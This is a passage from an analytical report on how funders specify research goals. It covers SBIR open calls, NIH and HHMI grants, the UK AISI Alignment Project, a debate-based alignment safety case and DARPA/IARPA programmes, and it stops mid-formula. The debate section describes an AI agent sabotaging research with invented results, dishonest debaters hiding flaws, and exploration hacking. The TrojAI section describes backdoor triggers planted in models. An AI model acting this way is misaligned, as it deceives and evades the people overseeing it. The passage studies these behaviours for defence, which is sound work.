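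Howell and colleagues' results hardly changed when they controlled for a company's age, size and technology. Among 507 companies that had applied to a specified call and later applied to an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 16 percentage points. It raised the chance of venture capital by only 6 points, and that effect was no longer statistically significant with the controls included. So the result for contracts probably doesn't depend on open calls attracting new companies, but the result for venture capital may.

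Open awards also made companies look for a customer, and this difference is harder to separate from openness. A company had to show that its product was feasible together with an Air Force partner that might want to buy it. It therefore spent its three months looking for such a partner, and could then tell investors that it had found one. Howell and colleagues think this is part of why the open calls worked. But the Air Force could ask the winner of a specified award to do the same, so some of the benefit may come from the search rather than from the freedom to choose the topic.

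The measure of adoption is also loose, because it matches awards to later contracts by company, not by technology. Aevum, which designs drone-launched rockets, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. The two sides had presumably begun discussing a contract of that size before the award.

### Between open and specified

The main comparison is between two extremes, but a government that commissions safety research would more often want something in between, such as a call that names a problem and leaves the result open. Howell and colleagues have some evidence on this, because the Air Force's specified topics varied in how specific they were. The researchers turned the text of each proposal into a list of numbers, measured how much the proposals within a topic differed from one another, and treated the third of topics with the most varied proposals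 as less specific.

Winning an award in a more specific topic lowered a company's chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points, while winning in a less specific one raised it by 4. With controls for the companies' characteristics, the increase for less specific topics falls to under 2 points. The gap for defence contracts was only weakly significant, and it disappeared with the controls. The measure of specificity depends on what companies proposed, not on how the Air Force worded the topic, so an inventive group of applicants could make a narrow topic look broad.

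Evidence from the US Department of Energy is similarly suggestive. Its SBIR topics name a field such as geothermal energy or solar hardware, and an earlier study by Howell found that its awards had large benefits. However, the department also funds more newcomers, who accounted for most of the benefits in that study.

### Later evidence on open calls

In 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open call a year. *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, compares how often Phase 1 winners at three departments went on to Phase 2. Winners of specified awards progressed more often than winners of open awards at Defense and less often at Energy, while Health and Human Services showed no significant difference.

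The Defense result may fit Howell and colleagues' findings, though it seems to contradict them. They found that specified awards lead to more SBIR awards, and a Phase 2 award is an SBIR award. GAO considered the data on the next stage, when companies sell what they have developed, too unreliable to compare the two kinds of call. It also compared winners only with other winners, so its figures do not measure the effect of either kind of award.

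The label "open" had also become less informative about a topic's breadth. GAO rated more than half of the Defense Department's open topics in 2023 as somewhat narrow, and about a third of the Energy Department's specified topics as fairly broad. A department can meet a legal requirement to hold an open call without giving applicants much more freedom.

Evidence that open calls attract new companies is stronger. GAO found in an earlier analysis that 43 per cent of the companies with open Air Force awards had no previous federal contracts, compared with 14 per cent of those with specified awards. The burden of open calls falls largely on reviewers. A National Academies committee reported in *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026) that smaller parts of the Defense Department struggled to find people who could judge the proposals, many of which did not fit their needs. DARPA wanted to narrow its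 open calls for this reason. The committee took its evidence on adoption from Howell and colleagues, so its favourable view of the Air Force programme does not independently confirm their findings.

The Air Force has kept using both open and specified calls. The *Get Funded* page of AFWERX, the service's innovation office, lists calls on specific topics that open in December 2026.

### The price of moving scientists

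A specified call may also fail to attract the people the funder wants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American academic research in medicine, issues calls on particular diseases, populations or methods alongside its ordinary grants. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), funders had long assumed researchers would adjust their work to such calls, but nobody knew whether they did or how much it cost.

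Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used about 450 of these calls, which typically offered $2 million to $3 million each, to estimate how much extra money would make up for a topic being less familiar to a scientist. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work, looked at who pursued it, and compared the effect of similarity with the effect of money. Scientists responded much more to calls that were close to what they already did, according to the American Economic Association's summary.

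The relevant amount is a scientist's expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. If a funder doubles the money for a call and twice as many equally strong scientists apply, each can expect no more than before. Myers's model allows for this competition.

In a 2018 draft, Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which he considered a small change, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The draft's abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The abstract of the published article calls the necessary funding "substantial" but gives no figure.

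Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, using groups of applications that had gone to the same institute and the same kind of review panel in the same year. In the published article, he concluded that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. In the draft, he had thought the costs and benefits were about equal.

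The benefit Myers describes comes from who applies, so a funder might not get it by narrowing the topic of someone who already holds a grant. Institutes may also tend to name topics just as they become promising, in which case the grants would look productive even if the calls added little. But Myers gives a reason to doubt that open calls are always better, and he studied academic scientists, who resemble most alignment researchers more closely than defence start-ups do.

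### Long funding for people

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of treating scientists after a funder has chosen them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, appoints scientists for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The NIH's standard project grants have shorter review cycles and deliverables agreed in advance, and they are hard to renew if the project fails.

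The researchers followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work until 2006. The comparison group was nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The researchers weighted the scientists so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. They then compared the change in each group's output:

effect = (HHMI after − HHMI before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

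This removes any fixed difference between the groups, as well as any trend that affected both of them equally.

The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than would be expected from the comparison, and 96 per cent more papers among the most cited 1 per cent. They also published about a third more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. If HHMI had only picked people who were about to become more successful, one would expect fewer of these poorly cited papers, so the pattern suggests that the scientists took more risks. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the scientists moved into newer subjects.

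HHMI gives its scientists generous funding and prestige as well as time, and either the money or the prestige could help them recruit better staff. Its selection committee may also have seen promise that did not show up in publication records. There was no comparison with candidates who narrowly missed selection to rule this out.

HHMI and standard NIH grants differed in how much time they gave scientists and what happened if a project failed. The study doesn't compare open topics with specified ones, since most scientists with standard NIH grants had proposed their own projects. A government could therefore combine either an open or a specified topic with HHMI's terms or with quarterly deliverables.

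Later evidence is less encouraging about changing how researchers behave. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American academics about hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms. Longer grants made only tenured researchers more willing to take risks, and the effects were small. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's terms affect who applies more than how the winners work. But the academics were only saying what they would do, with no real funding at stake.

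### Applying the results to AI safety

Congress wanted the SBIR programme to bring new companies into defence and get their products to market, so contracts and venture capital are reasonable measures of whether it worked, but they are poor measures of safety. A company that used a safety grant to build a more capable agent, and raised $20 million for it, would count as a success. A team that showed that a popular safeguard fails would probably have nothing to patent and might find no investor, although a government could value that result highly. Citations are a little better, but an alignment method may be highly cited only because it is fashionable.

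Open calls worked for the Air Force because companies were already building products for private customers and could show the service uses for them that it had not thought of. This reason applies to some kinds of safety research better than others. It could apply to software that monitors AI agents or tools that protect a model from theft, which companies have their own reasons to buy. For these, a government would probably do well not to specify the product.

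It is much less likely that a company already has a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors and would offer it if asked. An open call may bring in mostly proposals for products that already have a market, and few for producing knowledge that only a government would pay for. Naming the problem helps, and Myers's findings suggest that academics will respond if the problem is close to their work or the funding is large enough. None of the three studies gives much support for also specifying the result in advance.

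Funders of AI safety research could repeat the Air Force comparison if they kept the scores of rejected applicants, but their schemes would have to be much larger. AISI's first round of grants had 20 winners. If these were compared with 20 near-misses, and the success rate was around 30 per cent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 28 percentage points, more than twice the largest effect of an open award in the Air Force study. With 200 in each group, the margin would be about 9 points. Several governments could pool their results if they agreed on what to count.

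AISI's guidance for those grants also allowed for some random selection of applications. If a funder used a lottery to choose among proposals that its reviewers could not rank, it would get a cleaner comparison than near-misses provide. Some years later, it could ask experts to rate the work of winners and losers without telling them who had received the money. The experts would still disagree about what counts as progress in alignment, but they would not have to agree before the call went out.

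## From a safety goal to a list of research questions

A government may want AI systems to stay under human control, but mathematicians and psychologists need more specific questions before they can start work. AISI has tried to turn this goal into research questions through the Alignment Project, which it launched on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and AI companies.

The UK government's official listing, *The Alignment Project*, has an "Objectives" section in which AISI explains why it set up the fund but gives no measure of success. AISI put the detail into a long list of research questions on the project's website.

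### Two challenges, eleven disciplines

The list starts from two challenges in AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first, control, is to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to. The second, alignment, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Together they cover nearly all of the field. In AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an applicant complained during the call that the two questions were "quite broad" and asked whether only the listed topics would be funded. AISI replied that it was open to other innovative topics relevant to AI safety.

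AISI then divided the challenges among disciplines. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation
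- AI control

AISI sorted its list by discipline, rather than by dangers such as sabotage and deception, because it wanted to recruit people who had never worked on AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, advertised the fund and a related conference to users of Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs. He wrote that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory and other branches of theory working on safety (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*).

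AISI gives each discipline the part of the problem it has tools for. Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem needs, so AISI asks them when a weak judge can reliably check a much stronger system. On the game theory page, AISI asks how limits on an AI's reasoning would change its behavior. AISI's *Learning Theory* is about why a model can score well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere. Interpretability researchers can help find the circumstances in which a model would misbehave, which should be easier than understanding the whole network.

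Some questions under these headings are much more finished than others. The examples below come from AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Several concern prover-estimator debate, a way of training AI systems to argue honestly.

| Question, in simpler words | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the existence proof for one of the debaters need an exponential-time algorithm? | A proof or a counterexample |
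| Can the bound on that debater's size be made smaller? | A smaller bound, or a proof that there is none |
| Is there a better definition of a stable argument? | Agreement among specialists that a new definition is more useful |
| How can anyone tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent? | AISI does not say, and expects the answer to depend on the subject |
| Are there quite different ways to build advanced AI that would reduce the risk? | AISI does not say, and lists no subproblems |

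A mathematician could answer either of the first two questions and know she had done so, but the last question is almost as broad as the purpose of the whole fund.

The level of detail doesn't indicate how important AISI thinks a topic is. The team behind the Alignment Project explained on the Alignment Forum that some areas have more subproblems because AISI and its collaborators had worked on them, which is why so many questions concern AI debate, a method Irving co-invented. The team had also deliberately favoured areas it thought other safety researchers underrated. As a result, an applicant in complexity theory receives a much more developed set of questions than the state of the field alone would explain.

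### How applicants complete the objective

Applicants had to choose the priority area closest to their project. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, they had up to 500 words to describe the problem and another 500 for the deliverables and timetable. These first applications had to meet all five of AISI's criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver.

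To meet the feasibility criterion, AISI wanted clearly defined objectives, a methodology and expected outcomes, so applicants had to supply most of what AISI had left out of its own objective. The innovation criterion may conflict with this, since AISI asks in *How to apply* for work that goes beyond incremental improvement. But AISI's own list includes making a known bound slightly smaller, which is very incremental, so the reviewers presumably applied the innovation criterion with some leniency.

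AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports the results of the first round. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It therefore rejected most applications on the basis of the short first application, and the published timetable allowed a week for that stage.

Shortlisted applicants spent about three or four weeks revising their proposals with an AISI research sponsor, a step the Challenge Fund also included. AISI kept the sponsor off the panel that judged the final version because it worried that sponsors would argue for projects they had helped shape.

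The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, which AISI has described both as the funding available and as the amount it awarded. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000, within the normal range of £50,000 to £1 million.

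One of the grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict the kind of model that training will produce. They will test whether changing one part of the model speeds up training, and whether greater predictability gives developers more control over the result. The first question has a fairly clear answer, but answering the second requires someone to decide what counts as useful control.

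After the award, AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, as it does in the Challenge Fund. Reporting typically includes a monthly call with the sponsor. AISI checks the final report to see whether the team has met all the agreed outcomes. It can enforce these outcomes even though its call did not contain them, because the researchers proposed them, the sponsor helped revise them and the panel approved them.

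If a team cannot finish, AISI may stop the funding or ask for part of it back unless the team has valid reasons. The wording of a theoretical project's goal therefore matters. A mathematician who finds that a conjecture is false has met the goal if it was to prove or refute the conjecture, but not if it was only to prove it. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Six months is enough for an experiment with existing models, but it is little time to prove a theorem.

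AISI and the government both said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. It had not opened by August, when AISI wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, so there are no terms or results to compare with the first round's. AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes. Its grants page refers applicants to "Problem Books and Research Statements", so it apparently still publishes questions for outsiders.

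### From a safety claim to a research question

Many of the research questions about debate came from an attempt to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In a May 2025 LessWrong post, AISI's alignment team explained how it uses safety cases to plan research. The team sketches the case a developer would have to make for a future system, looks for steps that lack evidence, and tries to turn each gap into a problem that an existing discipline can work on. It admitted that many of these problems were not yet concrete enough to start on.

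Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked through one such argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent to do research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take a person a week or two, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results that its human colleagues cannot check.

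The company tries to prevent this by training the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise the better argument, and that honesty becomes the best way to win. To show that the agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

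1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers, ε, stays small during use, because the company keeps training the system.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and 0.1 per cent of them are wrong, the company should expect about ten errors. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent uses each error to do as much damage as it can, so the company must show that successful sabotage would take considerably more than ten bad actions.

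The second claim faces a known difficulty called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can produce a long argument with a flaw somewhere that neither side can find with a realistic amount of computation. In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its answer into smaller claims and the estimator gives each a probability, under rules designed to make obfuscation a losing strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that this works under certain assumptions.

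Nobody can verify directly that the agent's answers are true, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process called M. In M, the debaters would follow every possible argument and counterargument, and a simulated human judge would rule on every line of reasoning. M would be infeasible to run, but if M gives true answers and the debate gives nearly the same answers as M, the debate's answers should be mostly true.

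"Nearly" brings in another assumption, because real training only gets close to an equilibrium and so reproduces a slightly disturbed version of M. The argument needs M to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities fed into it do not change its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims that must all be true. If each has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If each probability should be 0.97 instead, that falls to about 54 per cent, so the argument is unstable. An argument that needs only 11 of the 20 claims to be true is stable, because its conclusion is almost certain in both cases.

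Buhl and colleagues do not know whether the questions that matter in AI research have stable arguments. In their diagram, every claim is supposed to lead to a box of evidence, but they left the box for stability blank.

AISI derived several research questions from that box. Experimenters could make small changes to the inputs of a debate, with people and with AI systems, and see how often the outcome changes. Theorists could look for a way to turn unstable arguments into stable ones, much as error correction lets engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts. A stable argument usually depends on several independent pieces of evidence, so AISI also wants to know how a judge could tell that an AI has supplied 20 pieces that all trace back to the same source.

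A researcher could report a clear result from the experiment, such as that 8 per cent of outcomes changed, but she could not tell from AISI's question whether that was good enough, because AISI has not said how much instability the safety case allows. In prover-estimator debate, an unstable question should get no answer rather than a false one. That lowers the stakes, because widespread instability would make the method useless before it made it dangerous.

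### What later research can settle

Later papers on debate show that the form of a question affects what its answer can tell us. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the human oversight a debate requires as the smallest number of bits of the debate that a judge must read to reach the right decision, and proves that this number can be small. Other mathematicians can check the proof, but it is about mathematical functions, and a person who reads a few lines of a long argument may not behave like the judge in the theorem.

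*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) asks more narrowly whether a weaker judge rewards a stronger model's answers more accurately after a debate than when it sees only the answer or hears from one adviser. Researchers can answer this question because it specifies a comparison. But the paper also cites earlier experiments in which debate and three other forms of oversight worked less well as the supervised system became stronger, so a favourable result with today's models may not carry over to the systems AISI is worried about.

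There is also new evidence on judges. A company could not afford to have a person decide every debate in training, so Buhl and colleagues have a model imitate human judges. Their safety case requires the people to be mostly right and the model to copy them accurately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title a difference between people and weaker models that could undermine the imitation. The safety case makes it easy to see which step this result affects, which a loose list of topics would not have done.

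### When the argument has the wrong structure

Researchers could solve every problem derived from a safety case and still not have a safe system if the argument connecting the problems was wrong. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a dishonest debater uses a word in different senses in different parts of its argument. For instance, "safe" might mean "passed its tests" in one part and "unable to cause harm" in another. Judges who each see only the end of one line of reasoning would approve every step. M would produce the same wrong answer, since it consults its judges in the same way. Even a perfect theorem about stability would then show only that the debate reproduces that wrong answer.

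Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that some truths may be hard to defend by argument. Experienced researchers, for example, often have a sense of which project will work but cannot break it down into claims. Buhl and colleagues also claim that the main obstacle to reaching a good equilibrium is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies it does not want training to reinforce. They call their reasoning for this "mostly a hunch" and left its evidence box blank too. AISI can fund work on these weaknesses because Buhl and colleagues noticed them, but nobody will apply for a grant to fix a weakness that is missing from the diagram unless they think of it independently.

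Newer papers question parts of the framework. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, but according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debate can confirm a true claim while one side steers how the judge interprets the evidence. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises the usual focus on which problems a judge could check in principle, and puts learning at the centre instead. AISI has a separate page on learning theory, so it already partly allows for the second objection.

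Safety engineers have a broader complaint, that AI researchers have mostly written safety cases about the decision to release a finished model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that in industries such as aviation, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they pass tests. A safety case that starts at release produces no research questions about earlier choices, such as what to leave out of the training data or how the company should manage its staff.

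The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch relies heavily on how the company trains its agent. But Buhl and colleagues start with a model already trained on large amounts of text, and they do not ask whether the company should have done that initial training differently. A funder that took all its questions from this sketch would have no reason to pay for research on changing the initial training.

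One defence is that many of the questions would be useful even if debate failed. A commenter on the LessWrong post did not expect debate to work but was glad that it led to subproblems of wider use. The commenter also suggested other starting points, such as asking what would make training on human feedback work, and AISI's team agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate. Exploration hacking, for example, could affect almost any method that relies on training. By contrast, exactly how much computing power prover-estimator debate needs matters much less if another protocol replaces it, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposed a new one in October 2026. A funder that doubts its own argument could therefore sketch two or three rival safety cases and prioritise the questions that appear in more than one.

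### Asking the experts to agree

A funder can avoid relying on a single argument by asking a large group of experts what matters. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore. The following month the organisers published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, whose editors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The Singapore Consensus groups research under three headings: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that rival companies and countries might be willing to share because all would benefit.

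This approach is better than a safety case at choosing fields. If debate failed, the Singapore list would lose only one topic. The participants could also notice gaps that a small team with a favourite method might miss. But the check is not wholly independent. Feakins and colleagues note that the Singapore document takes its definition of a safety case from the AI researchers whose approach they criticise.

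The document is much less useful for telling when the work is done. Experts who disagree about methods can agree that the field needs better ways to measure risk or supervise capable systems, partly because such phrases do not commit anyone to a particular test. A researcher could show that her project belonged under one of the headings, work on it for ten years, and publish good results without any signatory being able to say that the question was closed.

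### The lists that departments publish

British government departments publish their own lists, called Areas of Research Interest. The practice began after Sir Paul Nurse, in his 2015 review of the research councils, urged departments to tell academics more clearly what they wanted to know. Officials describe the policy problems they need evidence on, often as questions, and researchers can use the list to plan a project or contact the department. Like Rothschild's customer, a department says what it needs, but the list does not normally come with money, so someone else usually has to pay the contractor.

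The questions start from decisions that officials face, so they are likely to include matters that neither a theorist nor an international panel would think to raise. Some can be settled, such as what share of hospitals let AI agents change patient records, which a department could learn from a competent survey. A researcher asked how AI agents will alter the risk to critical infrastructure could write a useful report but never give a final answer, because the agents and the infrastructure would both keep changing.

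When a research question is meant to inform a decision, the practical test is whether an official now knows enough to make that decision. A researcher usually can't judge this from a published list, which seldom includes the decision, its deadline, or the findings that would change the department's mind. A department could add all three without learning more about AI. The researcher would then at least know when an answer had come too late to be useful.

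## Objectives stated as test scores

Government departments rarely say how to tell when someone has answered the questions they publish. A funder can do this by setting a task, a dataset and a score, and letting researchers choose their own methods. This specifies the result and the measure about as tightly as anyone can. DARPA has run research this way, on and off, since 1971.

### The speech targets of 1971

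When DARPA began its Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, hardly anyone had experience building a computer that could follow continuous speech. A study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell still gave the agency numerical targets to meet within five years. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, in a narrow task. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences and use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. Only errors of meaning counted, so missing a "the" was not an error if the system still fetched the right document.

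Several teams tried to meet the targets. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy was working shortly before a demonstration of four systems in September 1976 and met the final specification. It handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words from five speakers with an error rate of about 5 per cent, using roughly a tenth of the computing that the targets allowed.

Its builders had compiled every sentence the grammar permitted into a single network of about 15,000 states. The program searched the network for the path that best matched the sound, dropping unpromising paths as it went. This worked partly because the grammar allowed only about 33 possible next words at a typical point in a sentence. The grammar of a rival system from the company BBN allowed about 195, and that system understood 44 per cent of its sentences, according to a 1977 review by Dennis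 Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT. The study group had fixed the size of the vocabulary but not the difficulty of the grammar, so two teams could work to the same specification and attempt very different problems.

People still disagree about what Harpy showed. On one account, DARPA had hoped for something a pilot could talk to and felt cheated when it received a program that understood only the sentences its builders had allowed for. On the other, the researchers delivered what DARPA had ordered, and their search technique became standard in later speech recognisers. The two accounts are compatible, because Harpy was good at a task that was a poor stand-in for what DARPA wanted.

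DARPA did not fund a follow-on programme, and its support for this kind of research lapsed for about ten years. The lapse was damaging because DARPA was one of the main federal funders of AI, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) records.

### The common task method

Speech researchers also had to repair their reputation. John Pierce of Bell Labs had chaired the committee whose 1966 report ended most American funding for machine translation, and three years later he criticised speech recognition in similar terms. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, revived funding in the mid-1980s by making evaluation central. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) calls this idea "glamour-and-deceit-proof", a reference to Pierce's complaint, and says the evaluations were ones "that would make sponsors happy".

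DARPA paid several teams to work on the same problem with the same recordings and transcripts, an approach that became known as the common task method. The government's standards laboratory, now NIST, supplied fresh test material and ran the comparisons. Speech recognition had four rounds between March 1987 and February 1989.

The usual measure was the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

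S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "send the nearest ship to port" and the system writes "send a nearest ship port", it got one word wrong and left one out of six, an error rate of 33 per cent.

This score had two big advantages. It was close to what the customer wanted, since a transcript with fewer wrong words is nearly always better. The right answers were also easy to obtain, because people who listen to a clear recording mostly agree on what the speaker said. DARPA could raise the difficulty as systems improved, and vocabularies grew from about 1,000 words to 64,000.

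DARPA had wanted protection against exaggerated claims, but the test scores also helped researchers learn from one another faster. If one team halved its errors, the others could see that the gain was real, find out how the team had done it and try the same method on the same data. A newcomer without a reputation could also enter and show that an idea worked.

The scores overstated how well the systems would work in practice, though. A rule of thumb in the field was that error rates in real use were two to four times those in an evaluation, so a system with a 5 per cent error rate in the test might have a rate of 10 to 20 per cent in an office.

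Translation was harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. From 2002 researchers relied on BLEU, a formula that counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with human ones. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 that, in one official evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, BLEU had ranked the human judges' favourite sixth. BLEU was still useful for comparing two versions of the same system, but it was less reliable for predicting which of two quite different systems people would prefer.

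### Scoring explanations

The goal of DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was partly about users' states of mind. *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) gives it as helping users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA's call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, named two areas for the test problems: picking out events of interest in mixed media, and decisions by an autonomous system on simulated missions. The final product was to be a library of software that others could build on.

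Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say that users should trust the systems "appropriately", which presumably means believing them when they are right and doubting them when they are wrong. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer raises trust and does harm. DARPA therefore asked for several measures: whether users were satisfied with an explanation, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well the user and the system performed together, whether the user's trust was justified, and, as a bonus, whether the user could correct the system's mistakes.

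The teams' studies involved about 12,700 participants and showed that explanations could satisfy users without improving their performance. Users generally preferred a decision with an explanation to a decision alone. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need help, and a complicated explanation could make performance worse by overloading them. Explanations tended to be most useful when the AI was wrong. If DARPA had paid for satisfaction alone, a team could have done well with explanations that users liked but that didn't help them.

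DARPA had fixed the purpose, the problem and the kinds of evidence it wanted, but it had not set a single number for a team to beat. Because the programme had five measures instead, nobody can say whether it passed.

### TrojAI

IARPA was much more exact in TrojAI, its programme on hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. Such a model works normally until a particular trigger appears. For example, a model that reads road signs might mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it has a yellow sticker on it. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which began the programme, required teams to write software that inspected a model and gave the probability that it contained hidden behaviour. The software ran on the testers' machines without human help, and inspected models the teams had never seen. In the first stage it had 24 hours for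 100 models, or about 15 minutes each. The announcement described this as basic research, but IARPA was directing the research by any ordinary standard, because it fixed the problem, the result and the pass mark.

For each model, the detector scored −ln(p) if there was hidden behaviour and −ln(1 − p) if there wasn't, where p was the probability it gave to hidden behaviour. A perfect score was zero, and confident mistakes were heavily penalised. If half the models contained hidden behaviour, a detector that always answered 0.5 would score ln 2, or 0.693. The goal was to halve that score to 0.347, which a detector would just reach by giving the right answer a probability of about 0.71 every time.

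The score soon affected how the teams spent their time. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the early detectors were often right but gave poorly calibrated confidence levels, and that teams learned to clip extreme probabilities to avoid the worst penalties. Suppose a detector is right about 90 models in 100 and always gives 99 per cent confidence. Its average score is 0.47, which fails. If its makers cap its confidence at 90 per cent and change nothing else, its score falls to 0.33, which passes.

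Adjusting a detector's confidence in this way isn't quite cheating, since 90 per cent is a more accurate figure for a detector that is right nine times in ten, but it doesn't help the detector find more hidden behaviour. IARPA later switched its main measure to ROC-AUC. This is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen model with hidden behaviour above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Teams no longer gained by adjusting their confidence, but a ranking doesn't tell a user which models to reject.

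Leaving the method open worked well. The teams tried many ideas and settled on two families of detector. One looked for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, which was fast but worked less well on large models. The other worked backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which was slower but arguably did best in the competitive rounds. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of one team. A funder that had picked a single method in 2019 could not have discovered this.

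The main weakness was that detectors became specialized. When the testers ran entries from three image-recognition rounds on models from the other rounds, several that had done well in their own round did badly. One team, made up of the company Perspecta and university researchers, produced detectors that generalized better with each round, but moving from images to language still took every team a lot of new work. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the public leaderboard, warns that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

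The hidden tests worked as intended. Because teams could submit repeatedly, they might have learned the test set by trial and error. The testers checked for this in one round by holding back a further set of models, and found that detectors did about as well on those as on the official test.

In a round on language models, four teams' best detectors had perfect scores. The test set mixed clean models with models that contained hidden behaviour, and every trigger for that behaviour worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers then tried 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and one of the four detectors did roughly no better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors in an earlier round had performed only slightly worse on similar models. Still, an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, and IARPA could not tell from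 a perfect score whether a detector would find models with less reliable triggers.

When the programme turned to removing hidden behaviour, it needed a score that would reward a repair without rewarding damage to the rest of the model. It used this one:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

For clean models, which have no attack to remove, the first factor is set at 1, so a method that does nothing gets full marks on every clean model. In a snapshot of the results for language models from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52 and the testers' own sample code scored 0.45. Judging from the averages in the table, about three in seven of the models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. Triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time after the best entry's repairs, so someone who saw only the 0.52 could wrongly think the problem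 was half solved.

Reese and colleagues consider the programme a success in its core objectives, and its collections of models gave other researchers something to test against. But they say that removing hidden behaviour completely is still unsolved, and that today's largest language models make the older detection methods obsolete. They also found that clean models often have weaknesses that look just like planted ones, because the models have learned bad shortcuts from their data. A detector that flagged such a model lost points for a false alarm, even though the model's owner would probably have wanted to know about the weakness.

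### How a score fails

These cases all fit a simple model. Suppose a contractor can raise its score by doing useful work, a, or by doing things that help only with the score, b, such as tuning a detector to the quirks of one round. The score is a + b, but the funder values only a.

The funder pays w for each point. Useful work costs the contractor a²/2, and empty points cost b²/(2k), so k measures how easy they are to get. The contractor chooses a and b to maximise

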